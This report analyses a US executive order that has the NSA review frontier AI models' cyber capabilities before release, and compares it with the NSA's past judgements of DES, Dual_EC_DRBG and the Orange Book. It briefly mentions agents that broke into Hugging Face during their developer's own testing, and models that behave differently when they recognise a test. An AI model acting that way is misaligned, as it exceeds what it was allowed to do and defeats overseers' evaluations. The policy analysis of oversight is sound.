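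The agencies' first task was to develop a classified benchmarking process that measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The agencies share the results with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn how its own model scored.

They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The order does not specify how high this should be, or even whether it should be a score. Depending on the threshold, the definition could cover every new model from the leading companies or none of them.

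The order assigns this determination to the director of the NSA. The director must consult the national cyber director, the science and technology adviser, the head of CISA and, as appropriate, others from the Pentagon. The Commerce Department has a part in designing the process but is not on this second list. The director may ask CAISI about a model but does not have to. Consultation does not give any of the listed officials a veto.

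The order is not entirely clear about what the director determines. The preceding sentence is about setting a threshold, so a strict reader could conclude that the director sets the threshold and someone else applies it. DiMolfetta thinks the director decides which systems meet the threshold. That is probably right in practice, because few others will have both the classified tests and the authority to interpret them.

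The agencies then had to design a voluntary framework with developers. It lets a developer do three things:

1. Ask the government whether a model under development qualifies as a covered frontier model.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners".
3. Work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

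The 30 days come before the release to partners, which may be well before the public release. The order gives this period to the government alone and does not say how long before the public release partners should get access, although Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) says that the order encourages developers to give both the government and certain infrastructure operators 30 days of access. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer a week and still comply with the order.

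The inclusion of trusted partners shows that the review is meant to widen access to powerful models as well as to guard against them. Another section of the order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A hospital could use such a model to find holes in its network before criminals do.

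The last clause of section 3 specifies that the section does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing AI models. A developer may therefore ignore the review, or take part and release the model whatever the NSA finds. The order provides for no penalty for doing either, no inspections of developers and no way to appeal against a designation.

In terms of the five tasks of oversight, the NSA evaluates models and sets a threshold. It does not set safety requirements, since a developer whose model passes the threshold does not have to do anything. CFR's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* calls the order a shift toward federal oversight, while CSIS sees little willingness to regulate. Both descriptions are fair, because the order created a new review, but one much weaker than licensing would have been.

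The review covers only cyber capabilities, so it leaves out biological dangers and whether a model deceives its users or resists its developers' control. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as part of a wider shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, toward protection against external threats such as cyberattacks. According to the paper, the review could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the time allowed is too short.

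### A compulsory suspension, three weeks later

The clause against licensing limits only section 3. A later section preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of these powers later in June to impose export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Congressional Research Service describes the administration as "requiring Anthropic to suspend access" to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and suggests that Congress consider what this means for companies' compliance with the new order.

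Export controls are an imprecise tool for this purpose because they exist to keep sensitive technology from foreign countries and people. The NSA itself was caught up in the dispute. On 23 June, three weeks after Trump signed the order, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the agency had lost access to the model. The NSA was supposed to judge such models, but it evidently could not keep its own access to one when another part of the government intervened. The administration later lifted the restrictions.

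The episode is only weak evidence that the review is compulsory in practice. The framework was not yet finished, so Anthropic cannot have been punished for refusing to use it, and no public account links the suspension to a failed NSA test. But developers now know that officials have other powers they can use. A company might reasonably hand over a model early to try to avoid a later suspension, which would make participation less voluntary than the order suggests.

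### The unpublished framework

The framework was ready by early August. The White House held staff-level meetings with companies on 4 August to go over it, but did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies allowed to know the details.

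Axios expected the framework to set rules for how the government protects a model in its care, covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and insider risk. These rules matter because a stolen copy of an unreleased model could be more dangerous than the released version. It was unclear who would count as a trusted partner, or whether allied governments could. The order required only the benchmark to be classified, so keeping the framework private was a separate choice.

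The secrecy makes it hard to tell how much of a review there is. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the White House announced no agreements after the meetings. A columnist at Semafor doubted that the government yet had much to hide. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that critics worry the government may be quietly deciding which companies get a head start.

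The White House told major developers in August that the testing programme would not include open-weight models, DiMolfetta reports. The administration has not publicly explained the exemption, but there is a practical argument for it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, so the government cannot control who has early access. It also has no say over when a Chinese company releases a model.

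But the same facts make a review before release more valuable for an open-weight model, because nobody can withdraw it afterwards. If open-weight models stay only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, the abilities that lead the NSA to examine a closed model could appear in an unreviewed open one within the year. The gap may partly depend on distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September, the NSA and other bodies warned that Chinese companies were doing this with American frontier models, according to the NSA's *News & Highlights*.

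The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in late August that the agency wanted access to "all the models", but he did not specify what kind of access. DiMolfetta notes that it could mean using a model through a company's service, running a copy on government computers or testing the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not say whether any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model, and his remarks did not establish that the review was fully operational. By then, nearly three months after the order, no one had publicly confirmed that any model had gone through the review.

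### The Super Intelligence Force

In October, Trump added a second structure, the task force led by Jay Clayton, which he named the Super Intelligence Force. Its other members include Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the government's personnel office and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

According to the Associated Press, the Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and is supposed to consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. It has 120 days to produce a report, which should be due about 1 February 2027.

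The Force is a policy body and does not test models. The Associated Press does not name the director of the NSA among the Force's members, and Executive Order 14409 gives the Force no role because the order came four months earlier. Clayton's appointment could still affect the review, since a report from the Force might recommend extending the review to biology, making it compulsory or moving it elsewhere. The report's recipients could order any of these changes that do not need legislation.

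The newest addition is the Justice Department's own task force, announced on 5 November. It coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI and is the department's main contact with Clayton's group, according to MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force*. The task force has asked prosecutors to notify it when they seek to open an AI investigation and before they seek charges, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

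That gives prosecutors, instead of the NSA, some of the work of investigating and penalising failures. It will probably work best against people who deliberately misuse AI. The main federal computer crime law punishes intentional access without authorisation, so it applies easily to a criminal who tells a model to break into a hospital's computers. It is harder to apply to a developer whose agents break in during a test without being told to.

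### One model's path through the review

Suppose an American company is building a closed model that can break into hospital networks. It plans to give the model to selected partners on 1 March 2027 and sell it to the public from 1 April.

In January, the company asks the government whether the unfinished model qualifies. The law firm Skadden advised developers in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) to plan for this when they set release dates. The government runs the classified benchmark. After consulting the officials listed in the order, the director of the NSA designates the model. The company learns of the designation but may not learn which tasks the model passed.

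The company provides access on 30 January to give the government the full 30 days. Testers may want a version of the model with its refusals switched off. The Congressional Research Service expects participating companies to face more probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of attempts to make it misbehave. It warns that this information could become a target for attackers once it is collected in federal systems.

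If the testers find that the model can take over a simulated hospital network in an afternoon, they can tell the company, which may strengthen the safeguards. They can also help choose partners, perhaps a hospital group and the maker of its software, who then have March to find and repair the weaknesses. The order created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury and designed in consultation with the NSA, to coordinate such repairs. If the clearinghouse works, the month for repairs may be the most useful part of the process.

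If the NSA thinks a month is too short, it can ask for a delay, but the company can refuse and start selling the model on 1 April. To stop the company, the government would have to use some other law, as it did in June, and a different department would probably make that decision.

Small changes to the example would take the model out of the review altogether:

- If the company planned to publish the weights, the August exemption would apply.
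- If the model excelled at designing pathogens but was mediocre at hacking, it would fall below the threshold.
- If the company kept the model for its own researchers, there would be no release to partners and therefore no date by which to give the government access.

The third case is the most worrying because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during the company's own testing in the summer of 2026. A company may ask for a designation while a model is still under development, but the order does not call for the company to contain the model in the meantime.

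### What the NSA brings to the work

The NSA's clearest strength is that it both attacks and defends networks. Its director also commands US Cyber Command, the military's force for network operations, according to a nominee's written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026). Kosiba was once the technical director of a targeting office in Tailored Access Operations, the NSA's hacking unit, according to the NSA's announcement of his appointment. People with this background should be good at telling whether a model that succeeds in an artificial test could also break into a well-defended network.

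The agency also has recent experience with frontier models. According to a *New York Times* report that DiMolfetta cites, it has used Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A civilian institute can build a realistic copy of a network, but it could not lawfully test a model on a foreign government's real network.

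Secret knowledge of adversaries helps an evaluator judge how much a model would add to what attackers can already do, which a benchmark cannot measure. If a foreign intelligence service has long used a certain technique, a model that reproduces it gives that service little but could still greatly help a criminal gang. To tell the difference, the evaluator needs to know what each can already do, and much of that knowledge is classified.

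CAISI, a civilian evaluator outside the intelligence agencies, can already test models in classified settings and use secret material. The NSA's cleared staff and secure facilities are therefore a smaller advantage than they seem. The NSA is much larger than CAISI, but the public does not know how many people or computers it has assigned to the review. The order provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service found the resources for the benchmarking unclear.

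The NSA's independence is also doubtful, partly because it is a customer of the companies it evaluates. A presidential memorandum of 5 June directed the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, and an NSA official said in September that AI would speed up work that takes analysts days or weeks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). An agency that depends on a model may be reluctant to report something that would keep the model off the market. It may also want developers' cooperation too much to be strict with them. However, relying on the models also gives the NSA good reason to learn their faults.

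The agency is also part of the Pentagon, which designated Anthropic, one of the main developers, a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax its restrictions on certain military uses. Anthropic sued. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported in April that the NSA was using Mythos anyway, which suggests that the agency can form its own view of a product's value. But Anthropic could reasonably wonder whether a designation of its next model was a purely technical judgement, and it could not check because the benchmark is secret.

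Political pressure also affects the NSA's leadership. The administration's first choice for Kosiba's post was Joe Francescon, a former NSA official. It dropped him after the far-right activist Laura Loomer claimed he had donated to a Democratic congressman, according to The Record's *Former NSA insider Kosiba brought back as spy agency’s No. 2*. CAISI lost a director because of politics too, so moving the review to an intelligence agency does not remove this problem.

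There seems to be no public evidence that the NSA is good at judging whether a model will act against its developers' intentions. Evaluators can test whether a model is able to break into a network mostly by giving it one to attack and watching what it does. It is harder to test whether the model would do so without being told to, because it may behave differently when it recognises a test. Evaluators then have to vary the situation, read long records of what the model did and sometimes examine its internal workings.

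Some of the NSA's experience might apply to AI models. Agencies that guard against disloyal employees know how to watch for misconduct by people with legitimate access, and an AI agent inside a company's network has similar access. But methods for assessing people rely on information such as personal history and finances, which a model doesn't have. The June memorandum requires the AI that national security agencies adopt to be "steerable, and controllable", so the NSA has its own reason to learn how to assess models. Neither that requirement nor the classified benchmark is evidence that it has learned.

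## How did the NSA perform when it judged civilian cryptography and computer security?

The NSA began judging civilian technology in the 1970s, and enough of the files are now public to check several of its judgements. The agency has two missions, to read foreign communications and to protect American ones, and they conflict whenever Americans and foreign targets use the same product. If the NSA finds a flaw in a commercial cipher, it can report it and protect American banks, or keep quiet and read the messages of foreign ministries that bought the cipher. A cipher without flaws also poses a problem, because the NSA's targets can buy it. But both missions draw on the same mathematics, so the people with a motive to weaken a product are also among the best qualified to judge it.

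### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1972, the National Bureau of Standards, the forerunner of NIST, decided the country needed a standard cipher for commercial use. It asked the NSA for help because the agency "basically had a monopoly on serious cryptographic expertise", according to Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011). The NSA chose not to submit its own cipher. Dickie George, who worked on the evaluation, recalled that "we felt there wouldn't be a lot of trust". IBM supplied the winning design, and the bureau adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

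DES encrypts a message in 64-bit blocks, using a secret 56-bit key. Its security depends on whether an attacker can find a shortcut and, if not, on how long it takes to try every key.

The main protection against shortcuts in DES is a set of eight lookup tables called S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four. They are the only nonlinear part of DES, and without them an attacker could break it with simple algebra. IBM changed the tables during the NSA's review. According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, IBM's chief designer said at a public workshop that he changed them to meet a security requirement he had not previously known. Some critics suspected that the NSA had weakened the tables or hidden a trap door in them.

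The likely reason emerged around 1990, when academics published an attack known as differential cryptanalysis. Biham and Shamir, in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, used it to break a shortened, eight-round version of DES in minutes on a personal computer. The attack works like this:

1. The attacker arranges for the victim's machine to encrypt two messages, a and b, that differ in a known way.
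2. DES combines each message with the same key bits, k, by XOR, an operation that gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. If the attacker compares the two results by XOR, the key cancels out: (a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b. The attacker therefore knows how the inputs to an S-box differ without knowing the key.
3. If the S-box turns that difference into one particular output difference unusually often, the attacker can predict how the difference will pass through the cipher's 16 rounds.
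4. When a pair of encrypted messages shows the predicted difference, the attacker can work out some of the key bits.

*The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994), written by one of IBM's designers, disclosed that the design team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and had designed the cipher's tables, called S-boxes, to resist it. Each input difference belongs to 32 pairs of inputs, and the team allowed no more than eight of those pairs to produce the same output difference. An attacker who predicts the output difference is therefore right with a probability of at most 1/4 at each S-box the attack affects. The chance of being right at ten S-boxes is at most about one in a million, and the attack has to get through more than ten. Against full DES, it needs about 1.6 × 10^14 messages chosen by the attacker, or more than a million gigabytes,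 all encrypted on the victim's machine.

The design the NSA approved therefore withstood an attack that academics published only some 16 years later. How much credit the NSA deserves is less clear. George said the agency "had to change the S-boxes", whereas the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) credits it only with indirect help. Coppersmith says that IBM, after discussions with the NSA, kept the reasons for its design secret because explaining them would have revealed the attack to other countries. The secrecy protected a real advantage, but it also made honest work look suspicious for two decades.

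The critics were right about the key. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), citing a declassified internal history, reports that the NSA tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48 and that the two compromised on 56. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key has 2^56, or about 7.2 × 10^16, possible values.

In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that had cost less than $250,000 to build. EFF put its speed at more than 88 billion keys a second. At that speed, the machine would need about nine and a half days to try every key, and would find the right one in half that time on average. It was lucky in July, finding the key after searching about a quarter of the possibilities. The same speed shows what was at stake in the negotiations with IBM:

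| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at 88 billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 48 bits | 2.8 × 10^14 | 53 minutes |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 9.5 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 6.6 years |

The NSA understood the limits of the short key it chose. Bobby Inman, who became its director in 1977, later told Corrigan-Gibbs that the aim was to protect people and companies from competitors, but not from "a country with a dedicated effort" to break codes. In 1979, he had publicly called the claim that the NSA tampered with DES to weaken it "totally false". The Senate committee's public summary says that the NSA "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient", but omits the request for 48 bits.

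In fairness to the NSA, most of the scientists the committee consulted expected DES to be adequate for at least five to ten years, and it was. The first public break came in 1997, when a large network of computers took about five months to find a key. The more serious mistake was to rely on DES for so long. George admitted that the evaluators had not expected it to last as long as it did, and nobody had provided for lengthening the key. However, many users strengthened DES by applying it three times with different keys.

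The NSA also underestimated how much publishing DES would help outside researchers, who now had a serious cipher to study. Susan Landau credits DES with helping to create a community of public cryptographers. When NIST looked for a successor in the late 1990s, it could hold an open competition in which outside experts attacked each other's designs.

### The letter to IEEE

In July 1977, an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to IEEE to warn that publishing papers on cryptography might break American arms export law, which treated encryption as a munition. IEEE was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University, where Martin Hellman of Stanford and two of his students planned to present their work. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters at *Science* discovered where he worked.

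Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that publication was legal, but added that if a court disagreed, "we can't go to jail for you". Hellman presented the students' papers himself to shield them from prosecution. IEEE went ahead with the symposium, and the government took no action.

The Senate committee concluded that Meyer had written as an IEEE member and that no NSA official had prompted him. It also found no government harassment of researchers, although it acknowledged that vague rules created uncertainty that was bad for scholarship. The letter is therefore poor evidence of an NSA plan to silence IEEE, and the agency's own attempts to control research are better evidence of its conduct.

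The NSA reviewed some grant applications to the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research. One came from Ron Rivest, who used the grant to help develop RSA, a cipher that later protected most encrypted internet traffic. According to Corrigan-Gibbs, the agency's internal history includes a complaint that Rivest's wording was so general that the NSA "did not spot the threat". If it had, it would apparently have tried to stop RSA's development.

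Inman first sought a law to restrict cryptographic research, but found no support in Congress. In 1980, an academic body set up a study group, which included a member from the NSA, to find a compromise. The group rejected compulsory review and proposed that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to journals. An author who disagreed with the agency could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser, but nobody had to comply with the outcome.

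*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein 1982) reports that by 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers, objected to two, and resolved both cases with the authors. This record offered some reassurance to critics who had feared wholesale censorship. George Davida, the study group's one dissenter, still worried that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one. His concern was understandable because the Patent Office had earlier imposed a secrecy order on his own encryption device, then withdrawn it after protests. But review never became compulsory, and the system lasted about a decade before, in Inman's words, it "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied.

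Inman later told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign governments had adopted the new methods more slowly than he expected, so the damage to intelligence was smaller than he had feared. If he had to decide again, he said, he would ask how quickly strong cryptography could reach the people who needed it. The NSA had understood the mathematics but misjudged both the danger of publication and the civilian need for protection.

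### The Orange Book

In 1981, the Defense Department created a centre inside the NSA, later named the National Computer Security Center, to evaluate commercial computer systems. The centre published its criteria, known as the Orange Book, in 1983. According to Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015), the department had considered placing the centre at the standards institute instead.

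The criteria set out seven classes, starting with D for systems with minimal protection, and each higher class added requirements. The counts below come from Lipner's history and include repeat evaluations of some products.

| Class | Main addition | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can restrict access to their own files | 1 |
| C2 | The system records each user's actions and clears old data before reusing storage | 32 |
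| B1 | Labels such as "Secret" control access, and users cannot override them | 28 |
| B2 | A more rigorous design, with a search for hidden channels that could leak data | 6 |
| B3 | A security core small enough to analyse and test thoroughly | 5 |
| A1 | Mathematical verification of the design | 4 |

That makes 76 evaluations in 15 years, or about five a year. The centre's problems began with the wording of the criteria. The people who wrote them had worked together for years and shared an understanding of terms such as "named objects", but the evaluators who applied them often did not. One evaluator wrote on the programme's discussion forum that "security relevant" meant "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Some evaluators also demanded design documents that the criteria did not require for the lower classes, and because evaluators had the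 final say, vendors produced documents purely to satisfy them.

All this made evaluation "time-consuming and costly", as Lipner puts it. A rating could arrive when a product was nearly obsolete. Windows NT 4.0, which Microsoft released in 1996, received its C2 rating only in late 1999, shortly before Windows 2000 replaced it.

The NSA's centre also expected businesses to want the B classes and above, whose labels keep classified information away from people without clearance. That protection is central to an intelligence agency's work, but a bank has little use for it. Even in the military, a naval research experiment found a system built on the underlying model almost unusable for email. Few customers wanted the higher classes, and by the late 1980s the centre was concentrating on C2, the modest grade it had expected vendors to outgrow. The classes were also explicitly for standalone computers,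 as Schaefer notes in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, while customers were connecting theirs to networks.

The programme had some success. Most major vendors added the C2 features to their operating systems, and those features are now common, though Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway. The programme ended partly because of trade. The centre accepted only American vendors, European countries created their own criteria, and companies had to pay for two evaluations. In 1999, an international scheme called the Common Criteria replaced both the American and European criteria.

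The replacement kept much of the paperwork. By then, independent researchers were finding flaws in commercial products, and Lipner reports that evaluated products fared no better under attack than others. He had reviewed the Orange Book before publication and was not hostile to it from the start. If he is right, expert evaluators had spent years measuring how well products matched the criteria, which was a poor guide to whether someone could break into them.

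### The Computer Security Act of 1987

Congress had already limited the NSA's role by then. In a 1984 directive, President Reagan gave the agency authority over the security of some unclassified government information. Two years later, the national security adviser, John Poindexter, widened the definition of sensitive information, and officials visited private database companies to ask who was using their services. Librarians, businesses and members of Congress objected that an intelligence agency was moving into civilian life.

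The Computer Security Act, which Reagan signed in January 1988, gave the standards institute responsibility for protecting unclassified federal computers. The NSA kept responsibility for national security systems, and the institute could use the NSA's technical advice. Congress was evidently willing to give up some expertise for civilian control.

Although the law had given the institute the responsibility, it had few cryptographers and still depended on the NSA. In 1989, the two bodies agreed to form a joint working group with three members from each, which critics thought gave the agency too much influence. Two years later, the institute proposed a digital signature standard that the NSA had designed.

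### Dual_EC_DRBG

During the 1990s, the NSA seemed to move toward defence. *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) describes a change from delaying the spread of cryptography to helping private companies secure their networks, even though doing so could also protect the agency's targets. Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that NIST included in a 2006 standard with the NSA's backing, suggests the change was incomplete.

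Computers need unpredictable numbers to create encryption keys, so anyone who can predict a random number generator's output can often read the messages it protects. One such generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, uses two fixed points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is practically impossible. The generator starts with a secret number, s, outputs most of the horizontal coordinate of sQ, and uses the horizontal coordinate of sP as its next secret number.

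Suppose that whoever chose the points also knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person can break the generator as follows:

1. Collect one block of output. It omits 16 bits of the coordinate, which leaves 2^16, or 65,536, possibilities to try.
2. For each possibility that fits the curve, reconstruct the point sQ and multiply it by d. The correct one gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, and therefore the generator's next secret number.
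3. Use that number to predict the next block of output. If the prediction is right, so is everything after it.

A laptop could do this quickly with d, but the attack is infeasible without it. In August 2007, two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, explained the problem at a conference without accusing anyone of knowing d. The standard described how users could generate their own points, but a product needed the official points to gain government certification, and nobody had published how those had been chosen.

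The generator was also slow, so few people had an obvious reason to use it. NIST still kept it in the standard after the warning. In September 2013, newspapers reported on documents from Edward Snowden that described an NSA programme to influence commercial encryption standards. The *New York Times* linked the programme to Dual_EC_DRBG. That month, NIST advised people to stop using the generator, and in 2015 it removed the generator from the standard. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its products, though RSA denied knowingly weakening its software.

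No one has publicly produced d, so the back door remains unproven, but the circumstantial case is strong. The NSA's director of research later called the agency's failure to withdraw support after 2007 "regrettable". The episode also reflects poorly on civilian safeguards. NIST, though legally independent, approved the generator, and the International Organization for Standardization had included it in its own standard.

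The creator of such a weakness may not keep control of it. In 2015, the network equipment company Juniper disclosed unauthorised code in its firewalls. Researchers found that an intruder had replaced Juniper's version of Q with another point, which would have let whoever chose the new point decrypt customers' traffic.

### The British centre that examined Huawei

Britain's GCHQ also has a dual mission, but its evaluation of the Chinese company Huawei went better. In 2010, Huawei opened a centre in Banbury to examine the equipment it sold to British telephone networks. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who held British security clearances. After a parliamentary committee criticised this arrangement, the government created an oversight board in 2014, chaired first by a senior GCHQ official and later by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, GCHQ's defensive arm.

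The board's early annual reports were broadly reassuring, but in 2018 it said it could give only limited assurance that the risks were under control. The 2019 report described poor engineering in detail. One product contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, which made it hard to know whether Huawei had repaired every known flaw. Evaluators also struggled to confirm that the source code they had examined matched the software running on British networks.

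The board did not present these faults as sabotage, and the National Cyber Security Centre said it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused them. This made the reports more useful, because network operators could act on the engineering faults without first resolving whether espionage was involved.

Huawei left some problems unfixed even after they were published, and the board repeatedly complained of slow progress. Ministers, not the board, decided whether Huawei could stay, and they weighed the evaluators' evidence against diplomacy and cost. They allowed the company a limited role in 5G networks in January 2020, then banned new purchases that July, mainly because American sanctions had disrupted its supply of chips.

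### From ciphers to AI models

The NSA's technical competence in the 1970s rested on its knowledge of attacks on ciphers that academics had not discovered. It probably has no similar lead in AI, because private companies build the leading models and their researchers know them best. The NSA's knowledge of foreign hackers is still an advantage, but a narrower one.

The Orange Book is the closest precedent for evaluating AI models, and its evaluations were discouragingly slow. Operating systems stayed on the market for years, but an AI model may have a successor within months. The 30-day limit in the current American review prevents evaluators from requesting documents indefinitely, but it does not prevent them from repeating the NSA's other mistake of measuring what mattered most to the agency. An excellent benchmark of hacking skill could still miss the behaviour that harms ordinary users.

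The NSA's conflict of interest over AI also differs from the one it had over DES, when it had a motive to weaken the product. It now has a motive to get the most capable model it can, and perhaps to keep secret some of the software flaws that the model finds. There is no public evidence that it has withheld such flaws under the review, but the old cases show why developers and hospitals might worry. The danger from Dual_EC_DRBG arose when the agency helped write a standard, so that case is most relevant to proposals to let the NSA set safety requirements. An agency that only tests a finished model has less opportunity to plant a weakness in it.

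Outsiders could eventually check the NSA's work on DES because the whole cipher was public, but they can't check a secret benchmark applied to a closed model. The Huawei reports show that an intelligence agency can publish detailed criticism without revealing its sources. GCHQ had little reason to protect a Chinese supplier, though, so the reports are only weak evidence that the NSA would be as blunt about an American model that its own analysts use.

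## Can an agency that works in secret be held to account for its judgements?

Britain published its reports on Huawei, so telephone companies and members of parliament could judge the evaluators' complaints. Nobody outside government can do that with the NSA's judgements of AI models. Hickok objects that Executive Order 14409 requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes. She adds that the public cannot obtain the benchmark's criteria or results through freedom of information requests. Smaller companies and researchers therefore can't tell how the NSA set its threshold or whether it treats every developer alike.

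### Hiding the test and hiding the rules

There is a good case for keeping the benchmark itself secret. Publishing it would help adversaries. It would also let developers train their models to fail the test questions while keeping most of the models' hacking skill, and developers would be tempted to do so because a high score brings a review.

But the government has withheld far more than test questions. In August 2026, the non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework's text, its legal basis, the terms for participants and the identities of the "trusted partners", but not the benchmark or the threshold. It sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) cites press reports that a White House official had acknowledged the framework was unclassified but did not intend to "broadcast" it.

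The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that on 30 October the government refused to release any records on its framework for reviewing AI models before release, despite an agreement with the group in September. According to the summary of the letter in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the government had found 30 records totalling 60 pages, seven of which were the framework itself. Twenty-eight of the records were messages telling AI companies which partners could use a covered model before its release. The first dates from 25 June, about five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials were choosing who got early access before they had final rules.

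The government is withholding the framework mainly on national security grounds. That exemption protects only properly classified information, as the D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, has restated. According to the letter, disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The official may have been mistaken, or the government may have classified the document later, which its rules allow under a senior official's direction. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the claim.

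The lawsuit names four agencies but not the NSA. A suit against the NSA would probably have been harder to win, since a 1959 law exempts the agency from having to disclose its functions or activities.

### Early warning or approval?

Hickok contrasts the review with drug approval and vehicle safety, where the government publishes criteria, invites comments and keeps records that courts and journalists can examine later. The Semafor columnist agrees that secret tests do not inspire confidence, but he thinks Hickok expects too much. He says that nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe, and that the review's real use is to give the government a head start on what is coming. He expects the government to keep some of what it learns private because it would help with hacking and cyberdefence.

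He is right that the order does not promise that a reviewed model is safe, but customers may assume it does. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that companies could advertise having completed the review. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that in September OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". Neither the government nor the company has to publish the result, or even disclose that a review took place. A hospital deciding whether to buy Astra would therefore hear about the review only from the seller.

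The government could fix part of this by publishing a short notice that completing the review is not approval. The hospital would still lack a second opinion on the developer's claims, which is the whole purpose of evaluation according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*. The US Food and Drug Administration provides a second opinion on new drugs by publishing its reviewers' reasoning, while protecting the manufacturer's trade secrets.

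### Contesting a designation

Law firms that advise developers find little in the order to help a company that disagrees with the NSA. Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor notes that the order sets no deadline for the government to respond and that developers have "limited ability to challenge" a designation when the record is classified. Ropes & Gray adds that developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, and that the criteria do not go through the public comment process usual for federal standards.

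Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, put the complaint more sharply in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The order also leaves nobody to correct a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises it for letting the NSA's director both help set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside check on either.

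The label itself imposes no duty, but Wilson Sonsini's lawyers consider a designated model a strong candidate for export controls, which are compulsory. Ropes & Gray also expects informal pressure, because voluntary schemes with broad participation tend to become the standard of care expected of everyone.

The label's lack of legal force could even prevent a developer from challenging it in court. American courts generally review only final decisions with legal consequences, and a label that requires nothing may not count as one. If the government went on to restrict the model, the developer would have a better case. President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its wind farms near a naval site. In 2014, the D.C. Circuit held that Ralls should have seen the unclassified evidence behind the order and had a chance to rebut it. But the ruling did not give Ralls the classified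 evidence, and for an AI model, nearly all the evidence might be classified.

Congress has shown some interest in a public check. In a June letter to the White House, Senator Budd (2026), a Republican, praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" but asked that CAISI keep working alongside it and publish its research where possible. He did not ask for a right of appeal, but published CAISI results would help a developer dispute a designation by giving the developer a second measurement by government experts to cite. The administration had already told CAISI to stop publishing while it implemented the order, and analysts doubted that openness would survive if security agencies gained more control, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

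### What the Church Committee found

Most of the controls on American intelligence agencies date from an investigation in 1975–76 by a Senate committee under Frank Church. The committee found that the NSA and its predecessors had been getting copies of international telegrams from three American telegraph companies since 1945. By the end of the program, analysts were picking out about 150,000 messages a month. No court had approved the program, and the companies' customers didn't know about it. The companies had cooperated voluntarily after officials assured them they would not be prosecuted.

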